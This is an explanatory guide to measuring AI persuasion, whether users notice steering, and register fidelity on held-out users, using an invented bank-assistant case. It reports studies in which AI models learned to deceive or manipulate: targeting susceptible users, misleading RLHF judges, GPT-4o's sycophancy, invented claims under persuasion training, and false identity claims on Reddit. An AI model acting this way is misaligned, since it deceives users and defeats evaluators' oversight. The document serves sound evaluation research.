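# Measuring how convincing AI models are, whether users notice being guided, and how well models keep a register, on held-out users

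## What the three measurements are and why they need new users

A conversational AI model, such as a customer-service chatbot, can change what people think and do while it answers their questions. Evaluators can measure how much a conversation changes people's beliefs and actions, how often people notice that the model is guiding them, and how closely the model keeps to the style of language its operator assigned. Separate groups of researchers study these three things, and no established test appears to combine them. The groups also use different terms, so evaluators need to define theirs before they start measuring.

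### The terms

*Persuasion* is an intentional attempt to change someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through communication. A friend who argues for taking the train because parking costs more than the ticket is persuading. *Manipulation* is persuasion that works by bypassing or undermining a person's reasoning, often covertly, as when a salesman falsely says an item is the last one in stock. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, treat persuasion as an umbrella term that covers both manipulation and rational persuasion, which relies openly on argument and evidence. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, make the same distinction and also separate harm as a process from harm as an outcome. The salesman's lie does harm as a process because it gets around the customer's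 judgement, even if the customer doesn't buy. Whether it does harm as an outcome depends on whether the customer buys and whether buying was a bad idea.

Some definitions include intent and others don't. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) cite Burtell and Woodside, who define AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, and Carroll and colleagues, who count intent as one of four aspects of AI manipulation, along with incentives, covertness and harm. Intent is hard to establish in software, but evaluators running an experiment can mostly avoid the problem because they write the model's instructions and know what goal they put there. They can therefore use the word *steering* for a model's pursuit of a goal for the user's belief or choice, whether or not anyone tells the user about it. A waiter whose manager wants the fish sold tonight is steering when he recommends it,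 even if the fish is excellent and he describes it honestly.

*Conviction* here means how far and how firmly a user comes to hold the position the model argued for, including the user's willingness to act on it. It is not the name of a standard test. Two neighbours might agree after an evening's talk that a heat pump is better than a gas boiler. A single rating at the end of the evening would give them the same score, even if one pays a deposit the next morning and the other drops the idea as soon as a plumber expresses doubt.

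*Detectability* is how well users tell a conversation with steering from one without it. Suppose that only half the waiters in the restaurant have instructions about the fish. A diner who reports a push from an instructed waiter scores a *hit*, and a diner who reports a push from a waiter with no instructions gives a *false alarm*. Evaluators need both counts. A diner who suspects every waiter will catch all the instructed ones, and this shows nothing about an ability to tell them apart. (Signal detection theory supplies the arithmetic for combining the two.)

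A *register* is the variety of language that suits a situation and purpose. For example, a doctor writes "afebrile" in a letter to a colleague but tells the patient that the fever has gone. Linguists can describe a text's register fairly precisely as its position on a set of scales. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) draws on an analysis of Czech that reduced 121 features of language to eight such scales, including spontaneous versus prepared and factual versus attitudinal. *Register fidelity*, again not a standard test name, means how closely a model's text matches the register it was assigned, and for how long. The definition includes duration because an assistant can start formally and become casual by the tenth reply.

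*Held-out users* are people who contributed no data, feedback or reactions to building or tuning the model, its prompts or the test. Testing on people who did contribute, after adjustments made to suit them, reveals little about how others will respond.

### Three questions about detection

"Detecting AI" can mean that a user notices the steering, that a user knows the speaker is an AI, or that software flags text as machine-written. Detectability, as defined above, covers only whether users notice the steering, but much of the research on "detection" is about authorship.

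Milička and colleagues, for example, showed 254 native speakers of Czech pairs of short texts, one by a human and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and asked which text the human wrote. Some participants, chosen at random, learned after each pair whether they had been right. Their accuracy improved, and their confidence came to match it better. Participants without this feedback made the most errors when they felt most sure. The result matters for anyone who plans to ask users how confident they are, but none of the texts was meant to push the reader towards a choice, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people notice a push.

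European Union law now settles the authorship question for most chatbot conversations. The IDPC's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, explains that from 2 August 2026 the AI Act requires that users be informed when they are dealing with an interactive AI system. A bank customer who reads this disclosure knows that an AI is answering but may not know that the bank told it to favour one fund. Conversely, a customer may recognise the sales pitch but believe that a call-centre worker is typing it.

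AI-text detectors look for signs that a model wrote the text, such as statistical patterns in the wording or a hidden watermark. A perfect detector would flag replies from both a steering assistant and a neutral one, because a model wrote both. Its accuracy therefore does not measure whether users notice steering.

### Who wants these numbers

Much of the demand for these measurements comes from rules for the most capable models. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess. Its description of this risk covers strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It gives particular weight to long exchanges and to influence that people are unaware of or "cannot reasonably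 detect". Assessing the risk as described therefore requires measuring both belief change and detectability.

The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool whose safety chapter concerns only a small number of providers. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that participants at a meeting of the signatories' taskforce were discussing how to define realistic scenarios for such tests, which suggests that the method is far from settled.

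The AI Act itself is binding and applies more widely. Article 5 prohibits certain manipulative practices, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the prohibition applies even without intent to manipulate, although the threshold for a violation is high. One of the Act's recitals, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes both techniques that people are not conscious of and techniques that they notice but still cannot control or resist. The second kind matters for evaluation because a user who notices the push and buys anyway counts as a successful detection, so a high detection score does not show that users are protected.

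The large developers disagree in their own documents about how useful a test before release would be. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold, which Google labels exploratory, for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions, to a degree that could reasonably add harm on a severe scale. Anthropic includes harmful manipulation in the compliance framework it published in December 2025. OpenAI removed persuasion risks from its main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. It does include harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, but argues there that monitoring after release may address these risks better than evaluations beforehand.

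OpenAI is mainly concerned with influence operations and election interference, and the argument is fair for those, because the damage from a network of fake accounts depends on how many people it reaches, which a laboratory conversation cannot measure. The argument is less convincing for influence within a single conversation between a model and its user, the case Google's threshold describes, because a controlled experiment can observe that influence directly.

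Register fidelity matters to product teams at places like banks, clinics and tax offices, which want a model to keep the voice they have chosen throughout a long conversation, whether the customer is polite or angry. Safety teams also have a reason to measure it, because users may notice steering partly through changes in tone.

### Why the users must be new

Suppose a team tries twenty versions of an assistant's instructions on the same hundred people and keeps the version that moved them most. Part of the winner's lead is luck, because it happened to suit those people in that week. If the team reports that version's score as the assistant's persuasive power, the figure includes the luck. Testing the version on new people will usually give a lower score that is closer to what the public would give. For the same reason, machine-learning engineers test models on examples that were not in the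 training data, and the EU Code's glossary mentions this separation of test and training data as one way to show that an evaluation is sound.

People, unlike data, learn from being tested. Participants in the Czech experiment became better at judging authorship after feedback on only 17 scored pairs each. Users who tested earlier versions of a steering assistant, and were told afterwards which versions were steering, have probably learned in a similar way, so their hit rate would overstate how often ordinary customers notice being steered. Similarly, when judging register, colleagues who argued for weeks over what "plain" should mean in the style guide will tend to find a text plain if it follows the guide, whereas a newcomer may find it hard to read.

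### An invented example: the bank's assistant

The following case and its numbers are invented. A bank offers an assistant that answers customers' questions about savings and investment funds, and requires it to write in a plain, neutral register. This requirement covers only the wording, so the assistant could still push a product hard. Evaluators recruit 1,200 held-out users and split them evenly between two versions of the assistant. One version has instructions to favour the bank's own fund, and the other has no preferred fund. Both have the same register instructions, and no user knows which version is answering.

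*Random assignment* means that chance alone decides who gets which version. If the bank gave the steering version to customers in its branches and the neutral version to customers online, any difference in their choices might come from age, wealth or loyalty to the bank. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in ways that nobody thought to measure. Chance differences between the groups remain possible, but statistical methods can estimate their likely size.

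The 600 users of the neutral version form the *control arm*, the randomly assigned group that does not receive the influence under test. Comparing the two groups lets one experiment provide all three measurements. Some customers would choose the bank's own fund whatever the assistant wrote, because they know the name or already hold an account, and the control arm shows how many. It also shows how common false alarms are, since any user in that group who reports steering is mistaken. Both versions have the same target register, so if the steering version strays further from it, the goal of selling the fund is the likely reason.

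*Reliability* is whether a measurement gives about the same answer when someone repeats it under the same conditions. If two halves of a questionnaire about the fund ranked the customers in very different orders, the scores would be mostly noise. *Construct validity* is whether a score measures the thing it is named after, and a reliable score can lack it. For example, the bank might count clicks on the fund's page and treat the total as a measure of conviction, even though many clicks came from curious customers or customers checking the fees.

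Dementaviciute and colleagues demonstrate the difference. They adapted nine published automated tests of AI persuasiveness to a common set-up and ran them on the same fifteen models. Eight were reliable, meaning that separate halves of each test's items ranked the models in much the same order. Yet the average correlation between the rankings from different tests was only 0.25, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on a third.

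Refusals explain part of this, because some models decline manipulative tasks and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. A low score could therefore mean that a model persuades badly or that it refused. The rankings remained far apart even when refusals were left out. The tests range from honest argument to outright fraud, and Dementaviciute and colleagues conclude that a single persuasion score is informative about its own setting but not much beyond it. The study had no human participants, but its conclusion also applies to the bank, and any report of the bank's results should state exactly what was measured before calling it conviction.

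*External validity* is whether a result holds for other people, places, topics and conditions of use. *Internal validity* is whether the result is sound within the test itself. The EU Code requires model evaluations to have both and to be reproducible. Random assignment helps with internal validity but does not show that the bank's result would hold elsewhere. Customers in a study about an imaginary sum may be less careful than customers with their own savings at stake, or more suspicious because they know they are in a study. Location can also matter. Akbulut and colleagues, in their study for Google DeepMind, found significant differences between participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Holding users out of development does not ensure external validity either, because 1,200 people who are new to the assistant can still differ from the bank's customers in age, income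 and experience with investing.

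## Recruiting users, keeping them held out and obtaining consent

The bank's evaluators need 1,200 held-out users. Finding volunteers is easy because companies such as Prolific keep large panels of people who take part in online studies for pay. Making sure they are held out is harder. The evaluators also need to get people's consent without telling them so much that the results change.

Evaluators should freeze the model, its instructions and the questionnaire before recruiting anyone. If developers adjust the instructions after seeing the first 200 results, those 200 people are no longer held out, and the evaluators have to replace them.

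### Splitting by user

A *split by user* puts all of a person's data in either the development set or the test set. The common mistake is to split by conversation, which divides each person's conversations between the two sets.

Suppose ten customers have each had ten conversations with the bank's assistant. Five respond only to arguments about low fees, and the other five only to arguments about safety. The developers build a program that picks the argument to use with each customer, using eight of each customer's conversations to develop it and the other two to test it. The program picks correctly in all 20 test conversations because it can look up what worked on each customer before. With ten new customers it has nothing to look up, so it can only guess, and it is right about half the time. The test score of 100% therefore overstates how well the program would work on the public, even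 though no test conversation was used in development.

Researchers who work with large user records often split by user for this reason. Mosaffa and Rafieian (2026), in *The Privacy–Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization*, put the complete advertising histories of 263,494 phone users in the training set and those of 175,663 others in the test set. For the bank, splitting by account or household may be even safer, because couples often share an account and have similar opinions about money.

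Training and test data can be separated by date and still contain the same users. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark with this problem, in which a model sorts news articles into 15 categories with help from a user's earlier articles. All 323 test users also appear in the training data. To measure the effect, the researchers divided the users into groups of 161 and 162, trained models on one group at a time and tested every model on both groups. Accuracy averaged 0.784 on users seen in training and 0.738 on unseen users. Each user was seen by some models and unseen by others, so the gap cannot come from one group being harder to predict.

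The benefit of personal data also shrank for unseen users. Giving the model the person's own history instead of a similar person's raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points for seen users, but by only 0.65 points for unseen users, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Memorising particular people would produce this pattern, but Romanova and colleagues caution that they have not shown it to be the cause. Their models learned from only half the users, and a small real benefit for new users remains possible.

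One of their side experiments suggests how recognition might work. They trained models with each user consistently paired with one other person's history, and accuracy was almost as high as with the right histories (0.789 against 0.794). When they gave these models the right histories, accuracy fell to 0.761. The models may have used the wrong histories to identify users, or they may have learned what those histories contained. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

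### Other ways for users to leak into a test

People who rated a model's replies during training are not new users, even if they have never seen the finished product. Developers often use such ratings to build a *reward model*, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer, and then train the chat model to score well on it. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same reward model on 25 subsets of the data, split by user, and compared its accuracy on ratings it had and had not seen. In one of their two datasets, it did much worse on unseen ratings from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and the researchers conclude that the reward model had memorised this trait of its raters. A chat model trained on such scores may suit the raters better than it suits other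 people.

Meta encountered a related problem with the characters people chat to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reward model scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from user traffic, but in only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. The team had kept training and evaluation conversations separate, so testing on new conversations was not enough to prevent the inflated score. The team then ran an *A/B test*, which assigns live users at random to the old or the new version. The new version raised the share of people engaging by 0.05% but reduced the depth of their engagement by 2.9%. The team now treats a reward-model score above 65% as a warning. Random assignment made the A/B comparison fair but did not ensure that the users were new, because Meta also drew training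 data from the same platforms.

Pilot studies can also leak information about the test users into training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, wanted a training reward that resembled human judgement of computer programs. They ran a pilot on their own study's subjects, who checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The researchers then rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. This was a sensible way to imitate those subjects, but it based the reward on the habits of the people who would judge the model, and other programmers might check differently.

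The scoring rules can also fit the test users too closely. If the bank asks people to rate their suspicion from 0 to 10, the team has to choose a cut-off at which a rating counts as "noticed". Trying every cut-off on 100 users and keeping the one that best separates the two versions of the assistant will make those users look good at detection. The same problem arises if the team adjusts the instructions of an LLM judge (a language model that scores conversations) until it agrees with a particular group. Both the cut-off and the judge need to be checked on people who did not help to set them.

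Participants recruited through a panel may also not be held out, because panel members take many studies. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 UK adults through Prolific for three successive studies. They used 56,283 conversations from the first study to train a reward model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. In the later studies, the reward model chose the reply it rated most persuasive from at least 12 candidates at each turn. The later participants count as held out only if nobody from the first study could take part again. A few returning participants would hardly change the average in a study of this size, but they could in a study of 200. Panel companies give each member an identifier, so evaluators can bar earlier participants. They cannot easily bar people who took a similar study for another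 team, so they should ask participants about this at the end.

Wen and colleagues let each participant judge a given question only once, because people might judge a question better the second time they see it.

If the bank buys its model from a large developer, it cannot ensure that recruits played no part in training the model. Many will have used that developer's chatbot, and some of their ratings may have gone into training. One person's ratings among millions probably make no measurable difference to how the bank's assistant treats that person. Still, the bank can only vouch for what it controls, so it should report only that the users were new to its own instructions, tuning and test.

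### New users, new topics, new countries and later dates

"Held out" can refer to things other than people, and each kind of holding out supports a different claim.

| What is new in the test | What a good result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The result extends beyond the people who shaped the model | Whether it extends to other subjects |
| Topics | The result extends to subjects absent from development | Whether it depends on the people involved |
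| Countries | The result extends to another population, with its own language and rules | Which of those differences matter |
| Dates | The result has survived changes in news, prices or habits | Whether it extends to people absent from the earlier data |

A model can hold up on later dates and still do worse on new users. In *HORIZON*, Goel, Chitale and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from Amazon reviews for models that predict what a person will buy next. They trained models on data from before 2020 and ran four tests, which combined seen or unseen users with dates before or after the cut-off. BERT4Rec, a widely used recommendation model, got worse on unseen users but stayed competitive when predicting far into the future, so a test on later dates alone would have missed the weakness. Goel and colleagues also warn about splits that reserve each person's last few actions for testing.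 The same users then appear in the training and test sets, and one person's training data can come from a later date than another person's test data. In the bank's case, a model might learn from one user's April conversation that the markets had fallen, and then be tested on another user's conversation from March.

Testing on new users does not necessarily mean testing on new topics. Hackenburg and colleagues trained and tested their reward model on essentially the same list of about 700 British political issues. The reward model made open-source models 2.32 percentage points more persuasive on those issues. The gain might be smaller for pensions or fund fees, where people's existing views and the available facts are different.

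Different users may also write about different topics, which makes differences between them hard to interpret. When Romanova and colleagues replaced each person's history with a random stranger's, accuracy fell by 10.1 points. Much of that drop may reflect the change of topic rather than the loss of personalisation, because category labels alone, without any article text, reproduced 86% of the gap between a person's own history and a stranger's. The bank will have the same problem if it compares existing customers who ask about pensions with new customers who ask about savings accounts.

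### Why training on approval makes new users necessary

Training a model on people's approval rewards whatever earns that approval, including flattery and mistakes that sound right. Only tests with people who gave no training feedback can show whether the model has become more useful in general or has adapted to the weaknesses of one group.

Two studies from 2024 tried to show this with small models that are now well out of date. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In a therapy setting, the model learned to encourage harmful wishes, such as drug use, in users who would reward it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to recognise them from details in their profiles and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard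 tests for toxicity and *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference from the original model. Because the users were simulated and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, the study shows that such targeting can arise but doesn't measure how often it does.

If 2% of the bank's customers are susceptible, the 600 users of the steering version will include about 12 of them. Winning over six of those 12 would raise the group's average by only one percentage point, which is easy to overlook. A panel of confident, experienced survey-takers might include even fewer susceptible people.

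Wen and colleagues trained models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards replies that people, or a program imitating them, rate highly. They then gave 35 freelancers three minutes each to judge answers to questions about long stories. In one version of the experiment, the share of wrong answers that the freelancers accepted as correct rose from 41.0% before the training to 65.1% after it. On programming tasks, it rose by 18.3 percentage points.

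Later work has weakened that result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model had not seen the stories. Since the model could not learn to answer correctly under these conditions, it is not surprising that it learned to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% in the one set-up they retested. They did not repeat the tests with people. The freelancers' errors were real, but they are poor evidence of what ordinary training does. Carroll, who also co-led the 2024 study of targeted manipulation, and his co-authors still accept the general risk and note that it has already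 appeared in commercial products.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-known case, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but a small group of users liked it in an A/B test, so OpenAI released it, then began to withdraw it within days. Testing on new users did not help because the test measured their approval, which the model had already been trained to win. Evaluators need both new users and a measure that the developers did not train on, such as whether users made good decisions.

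Nie and colleagues at Meta were more cautious with this kind of data. They relied mainly on trained annotators, used predictions of users' reactions only to select training examples, and described the direct use of such signals in reinforcement learning as an open question.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reported that when a model was rewarded only for changing a simulated listener's belief, its invented claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six on one set of test cases. The model used false information in 73% of cases after training against a neutral listener, and in nearly all cases after training against a stubborn one. If real people shape models in a similar way, a persuasion score measured on the training audience could be too high or too low for a different audience.

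### How much to tell people

Participants have a right to know what they are agreeing to, but telling them about steering changes what they notice. If the consent form says that half of the assistants will push the bank's own fund, people will look for a push. Hits and false alarms will probably both rise, and the assistant may persuade fewer people than it would in ordinary use. A form that doesn't mention steering protects the measurement, but some people who sign it would have refused if they had known.

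The usual compromise is to withhold some details and tell participants so. The bank could explain in its form that the study is about decisions made with an AI assistant, that some versions of the assistant may try to influence the user's choice, and that the researchers will reveal the rest at the end. Both groups must receive the same wording, so that any extra suspicion affects them equally and the comparison stays fair. Both may still be warier than ordinary customers, so the evaluators should publish the wording to let readers judge how much warier.

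*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) is an example of delayed disclosure. The researchers recruited 152 people through Prolific, with approval from an ethics board. Some of them tried to persuade others to choose a particular policy, while OpenAI's o3 model did the same with a separate group. Nobody learned whether their partner was human or AI until the *debriefing*, the explanation given to participants when a study ends. The stakes were low, because people chose according to values that the researchers had assigned to them, and a good choice earned a one-dollar bonus. The bank can withhold less by telling everyone that they are talking to an AI, as European law now generally requires, and concealing only which version has a preferred fund.

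After the debriefing, a participant cannot serve as a naive user again. Each person can therefore give only one uncontaminated answer about whether they noticed anything, so a team that plans five rounds of testing needs five sets of people. Debriefing also affects follow-up surveys. If the bank debriefs people at once and asks about the fund a month later, their answers will partly reflect the debriefing, but if it waits a month to debrief them, they may act on bad advice in the meantime. Where real money is involved, the bank should debrief at once, even though this weakens the follow-up.

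### The University of Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. The team's abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, reports that AI-powered accounts replied to 1,061 posts without disclosing that they were AI. For one group of posts, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments to infer their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the team planned to inform the community afterwards.

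The team had a scientific reason for secrecy, since paid participants know that researchers are watching and may argue or give way differently from people on a forum. But the team gave up much of the control that makes an experiment informative. They discarded posts that users later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. AI replies written with personal details earned a delta 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, against 3% for human replies. The human figure came from ordinary forum comments, not a randomly assigned group, so the comparison is weaker evidence of AI's persuasiveness than it seems. According to the abstract, no user raised a concern that AI had written the comments, but nobody had asked them, so this does not measure whether they could tell.

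A third group of posts received replies from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas on the same forum, so the community was not held out. Leakage usually inflates results, but this version did worst of the three, at 9%.

The team told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators informed the public on 26 April. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) report in *How Far Did They Go?* that Reddit's chief legal officer then called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", Reddit banned the accounts, the lead researcher received a formal warning, and the preprint was no longer publicly available.

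Jaidka and Ahmed also analysed the 1,532 AI comments that the moderators released. In 67.2% of them, the AI either referred to the other person's identity or claimed an identity of its own. It falsely claimed an identity in 42.9% of the comments, sometimes posing as a professional such as a trauma counsellor or as a survivor of some ordeal. According to the abstract, a researcher had reviewed every comment to make sure that nothing harmful or unethical appeared. Evidently neither that review nor the committee's approval prevented deception that the recipients would have refused.

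### Workable safeguards

Independent ethics review is still the place to start, provided that the reviewers read the assistant's instructions and a sample of its conversations, including the worst that the team could provoke, as well as a summary of the design. Hackenburg and colleagues ran one of the largest persuasion experiments to date with approval from three bodies and informed consent from every participant, which shows that a large study does not need to be covert.

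Low stakes limit the damage if something goes wrong. The bank can give people an imaginary £5,000 or a small real bonus to invest, instead of using their own savings. It should also exclude people in financial difficulty and stop any conversation in which someone becomes distressed. These precautions make the study somewhat less realistic.

A full debriefing explains which version the person used, what goal it was given, and which of its claims were false or one-sided. Fact-checks by Hackenburg and colleagues rated 19% of the AI's claims as more inaccurate than accurate, and at least a third of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Identifying the false or one-sided claims takes work, but the bank should list the corrections, because a general statement that "the assistant may have misled you" leaves people to work out which facts to discard.

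People should then be able to withdraw their data, because they didn't know until this point what they were taking part in. Withdrawals can distort the result, since the people the assistant persuaded may be the most embarrassed and the most likely to withdraw. Evaluators should report how many people withdrew from each group. They also need to keep participants' identifiers to honour withdrawals and bar people from later rounds, and should store them separately from the conversations.

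### Checking a claim that users were held out

A reader who meets the phrase "tested on held-out users" can ask the following.

- Did the evaluators split by user, or only by conversation or date?
- Whose conversations and ratings trained the model and any reward model, and how did the evaluators keep those people out?
- Did anyone change the model, its instructions or the questionnaire after the first test user began?
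- Which people did the team use to set cut-offs and adjust automated judges?
- Could anyone from a pilot or an earlier study take part again, and did the evaluators ask about similar studies run by others?
- What did participants know about steering before they answered?
- How many people dropped out of or withdrew from each group?
- Were the topics, countries and dates new as well, and if not, does the claim stay within the ones tested?
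- Did the evaluators also report a score for users the model had already seen, so that readers can compare the two?

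## Measuring how far a conversation moves beliefs and actions

The bank's evaluators want to know how much steering changes customers' opinion of the fund and their willingness to invest in it. They can ask customers to rate the fund before and after the conversation, give them a chance to invest, and compare the steered group with the control group. The measured effect depends heavily on what the control group does and which outcome they count.

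### The procedure

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body that tests AI models), led three of the largest experiments of this kind. The most recent, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), includes every step an evaluator needs. It compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

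1. *Baseline rating.* Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on three scales from 0 to 100, which the researchers averaged.
2. *Random assignment.* Software assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI that chatted about a non-political subject.
3. *Conversation.* The two sides exchanged between two and ten rounds of messages, typically six rounds over 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human.
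4. *Final rating.* Participants answered the same three questions again.
5. *Behavioural task.* In one of the study's four experiments, the conversation was about a charity, and participants then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to it.
6. *Follow-up.* Months later, the researchers contacted everyone again and repeated the questions.

Users give a baseline rating before they are assigned to a version of the assistant, so that the assignment cannot affect it. At the bank, users would first rate, from 0 to 100, how good a choice the bank's own fund would be for them. After talking to one of the two versions, they would rate the fund again and decide whether to put a small bonus of real money into it. They would give a last rating a month later.

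### Calculating the effect

If the steered group's average rises from 50 to 58 and the neutral group's rises from 50 to 52, the effect of steering is 58 − 52 = 6 points. The steered group's full 8-point rise would overstate the effect, because ratings also rise by 2 points when people discuss funds with an assistant that has no favourite.

Chance can leave the two groups with slightly different baselines, so evaluators usually adjust for them:

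effect = (*S*₁ − *N*₁) − *b* × (*S*₀ − *N*₀)

Here *S* and *N* are the average ratings of the steered and neutral groups, where 0 marks the baseline rating and 1 the final rating. Within a group, people who start one point higher tend to finish *b* points higher, and evaluators estimate *b* by regression. With equal baselines, the second bracket is zero and the effect is 6 points. If the steered group had started 1 point higher, at 51, and *b* were 0.8, the effect would be 6 − 0.8 × 1 = 5.2 points.

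The adjustment also removes noise, which makes a real effect easier to see. Most of the variation in final ratings exists before anyone talks to the assistant, because some people already liked the fund. If baseline and final ratings correlate at 0.8, the adjustment removes about 64% of the variance in final ratings.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, a study of 76,977 people, Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for baseline opinion in this way. The study of expert persuaders needed a longer formula because each human persuader held many conversations and participants could return for more. Its regression also accounts for the policy under discussion, the participant's number of earlier conversations, and the possibility that some persuaders are generally more effective and some participants generally more agreeable.

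Dividing the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings spread, makes it comparable with results on other scales. If the bank's standard deviation is 20 points, the effect is 6 ÷ 20 = 0.30 standard deviations. But this figure depends on who took part. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. In the first of their four experiments, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, or 1.19 standard deviations. That implies a standard deviation of only about 11, which makes sense because people who are unsure mostly start near the middle. With the bank's standard deviation, the same 13.6 points would be 0.68 standard deviations, so evaluators should report the points as well.

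### Why a before-and-after change misleads

Without a control arm, the bank would report 8 points instead of 6. The error can be much larger if the evaluators choose participants based on their opinions.

*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of people picked for an extreme score to score closer to the average the next time. Suppose the bank tests the assistant only on sceptics, whose baseline averages 20 when the average for all customers is 50. Some dislike the fund, but others gave it a low rating because they were in a bad mood or misread the scale. If two ratings by the same person correlate at 0.8, the sceptics' second rating will average about 50 − 0.8 × 30 = 26 even without a conversation, and this 6-point rise is as large as the whole effect of steering.

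When a model argues against what participants already think, drift in their views can be mistaken for persuasion. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models in two surveys with 19,145 people in total. In the second survey, the chatbot always argued against the participant's own side. They could separate persuasion from drift because they gave other participants a placebo instead of a chatbot.

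Participants may also guess which answer the researcher wants and give it, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. Someone who reads ten minutes of praise for a fund and then sees the same question as before can work out which answer is wanted. Comparison with a control group removes only the part of this effect that both groups share, and the steered group has a stronger hint about the wanted answer.

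There is some evidence that demand effects are small. Costello and colleagues cite earlier research that found little sign of them in online experiments. They also found that people came to believe a conspiracy theory more strongly without becoming much more willing to post in its favour. A participant who wanted to please would presumably have raised both answers. In the expert-persuader study, part of the effect was still there months later, which Hackenburg and colleagues consider hard to explain by politeness. However, most of the effect had faded by then, and their argument doesn't apply to that part.

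The conspiracy experiments had no control arm. Costello and colleagues left it out because earlier experiments with the same method found almost no change among people who talked to an AI about something else. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI promoted a theory and fell by 12.1 when it debunked one, and the 25.7-point difference is still trustworthy because participants were randomly assigned. It is less certain how much of that difference came from promoting and how much from debunking. If belief among unsure people would have risen by 2 points anyway, promoting a theory raised it by 11.6 points and debunking lowered it by 14.1, which would weaken the finding that the two work about equally well.

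### What each control arm subtracts

| What the control group does | What the comparison removes | What the effect still contains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or watches an unrelated video | Regression to the mean, answering twice, the day's news | Using an AI, thinking about the topic, information, persuasion |
| Chats with an AI about something else | The same drift, and the experience of using an AI | Thinking about the topic, information, persuasion |
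| Reads a one-sided text | The same drift, and the effect of reading arguments for that side | Whatever a conversation adds to a text |
| Discusses the topic with a neutral assistant | The same drift, using an AI, thinking about the topic, and ordinary information | The pursuit of the goal |

The choice of control group can change the measured effect severalfold. In the *Levers* study, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than the message did, which made it 41% more persuasive. For GPT-4.5 the gain was 3.60 points, or 52%. These figures imply that the message alone moved people about 7 points and the conversation about 10. An evaluator could therefore correctly report an effect of about 10 points or about 3 for the same conversation, depending on the control group.

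A comparison group that chats with the model about something unrelated matters most when the topic is AI itself, because merely using a chatbot might change what people think of chatbots. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had some participants discuss policy proposals with a model and others chat with it about travel. Half of their topics concerned chatbots.

The models in *DeliberationBench* had no instructions to persuade, yet about 44% of the people who discussed a policy with one reported that it had changed their views, so even a neutral assistant evidently influences people. If the bank used a chat about travel as its control and that group stayed at 50, the bank would count this ordinary influence as steering and report 8 points.

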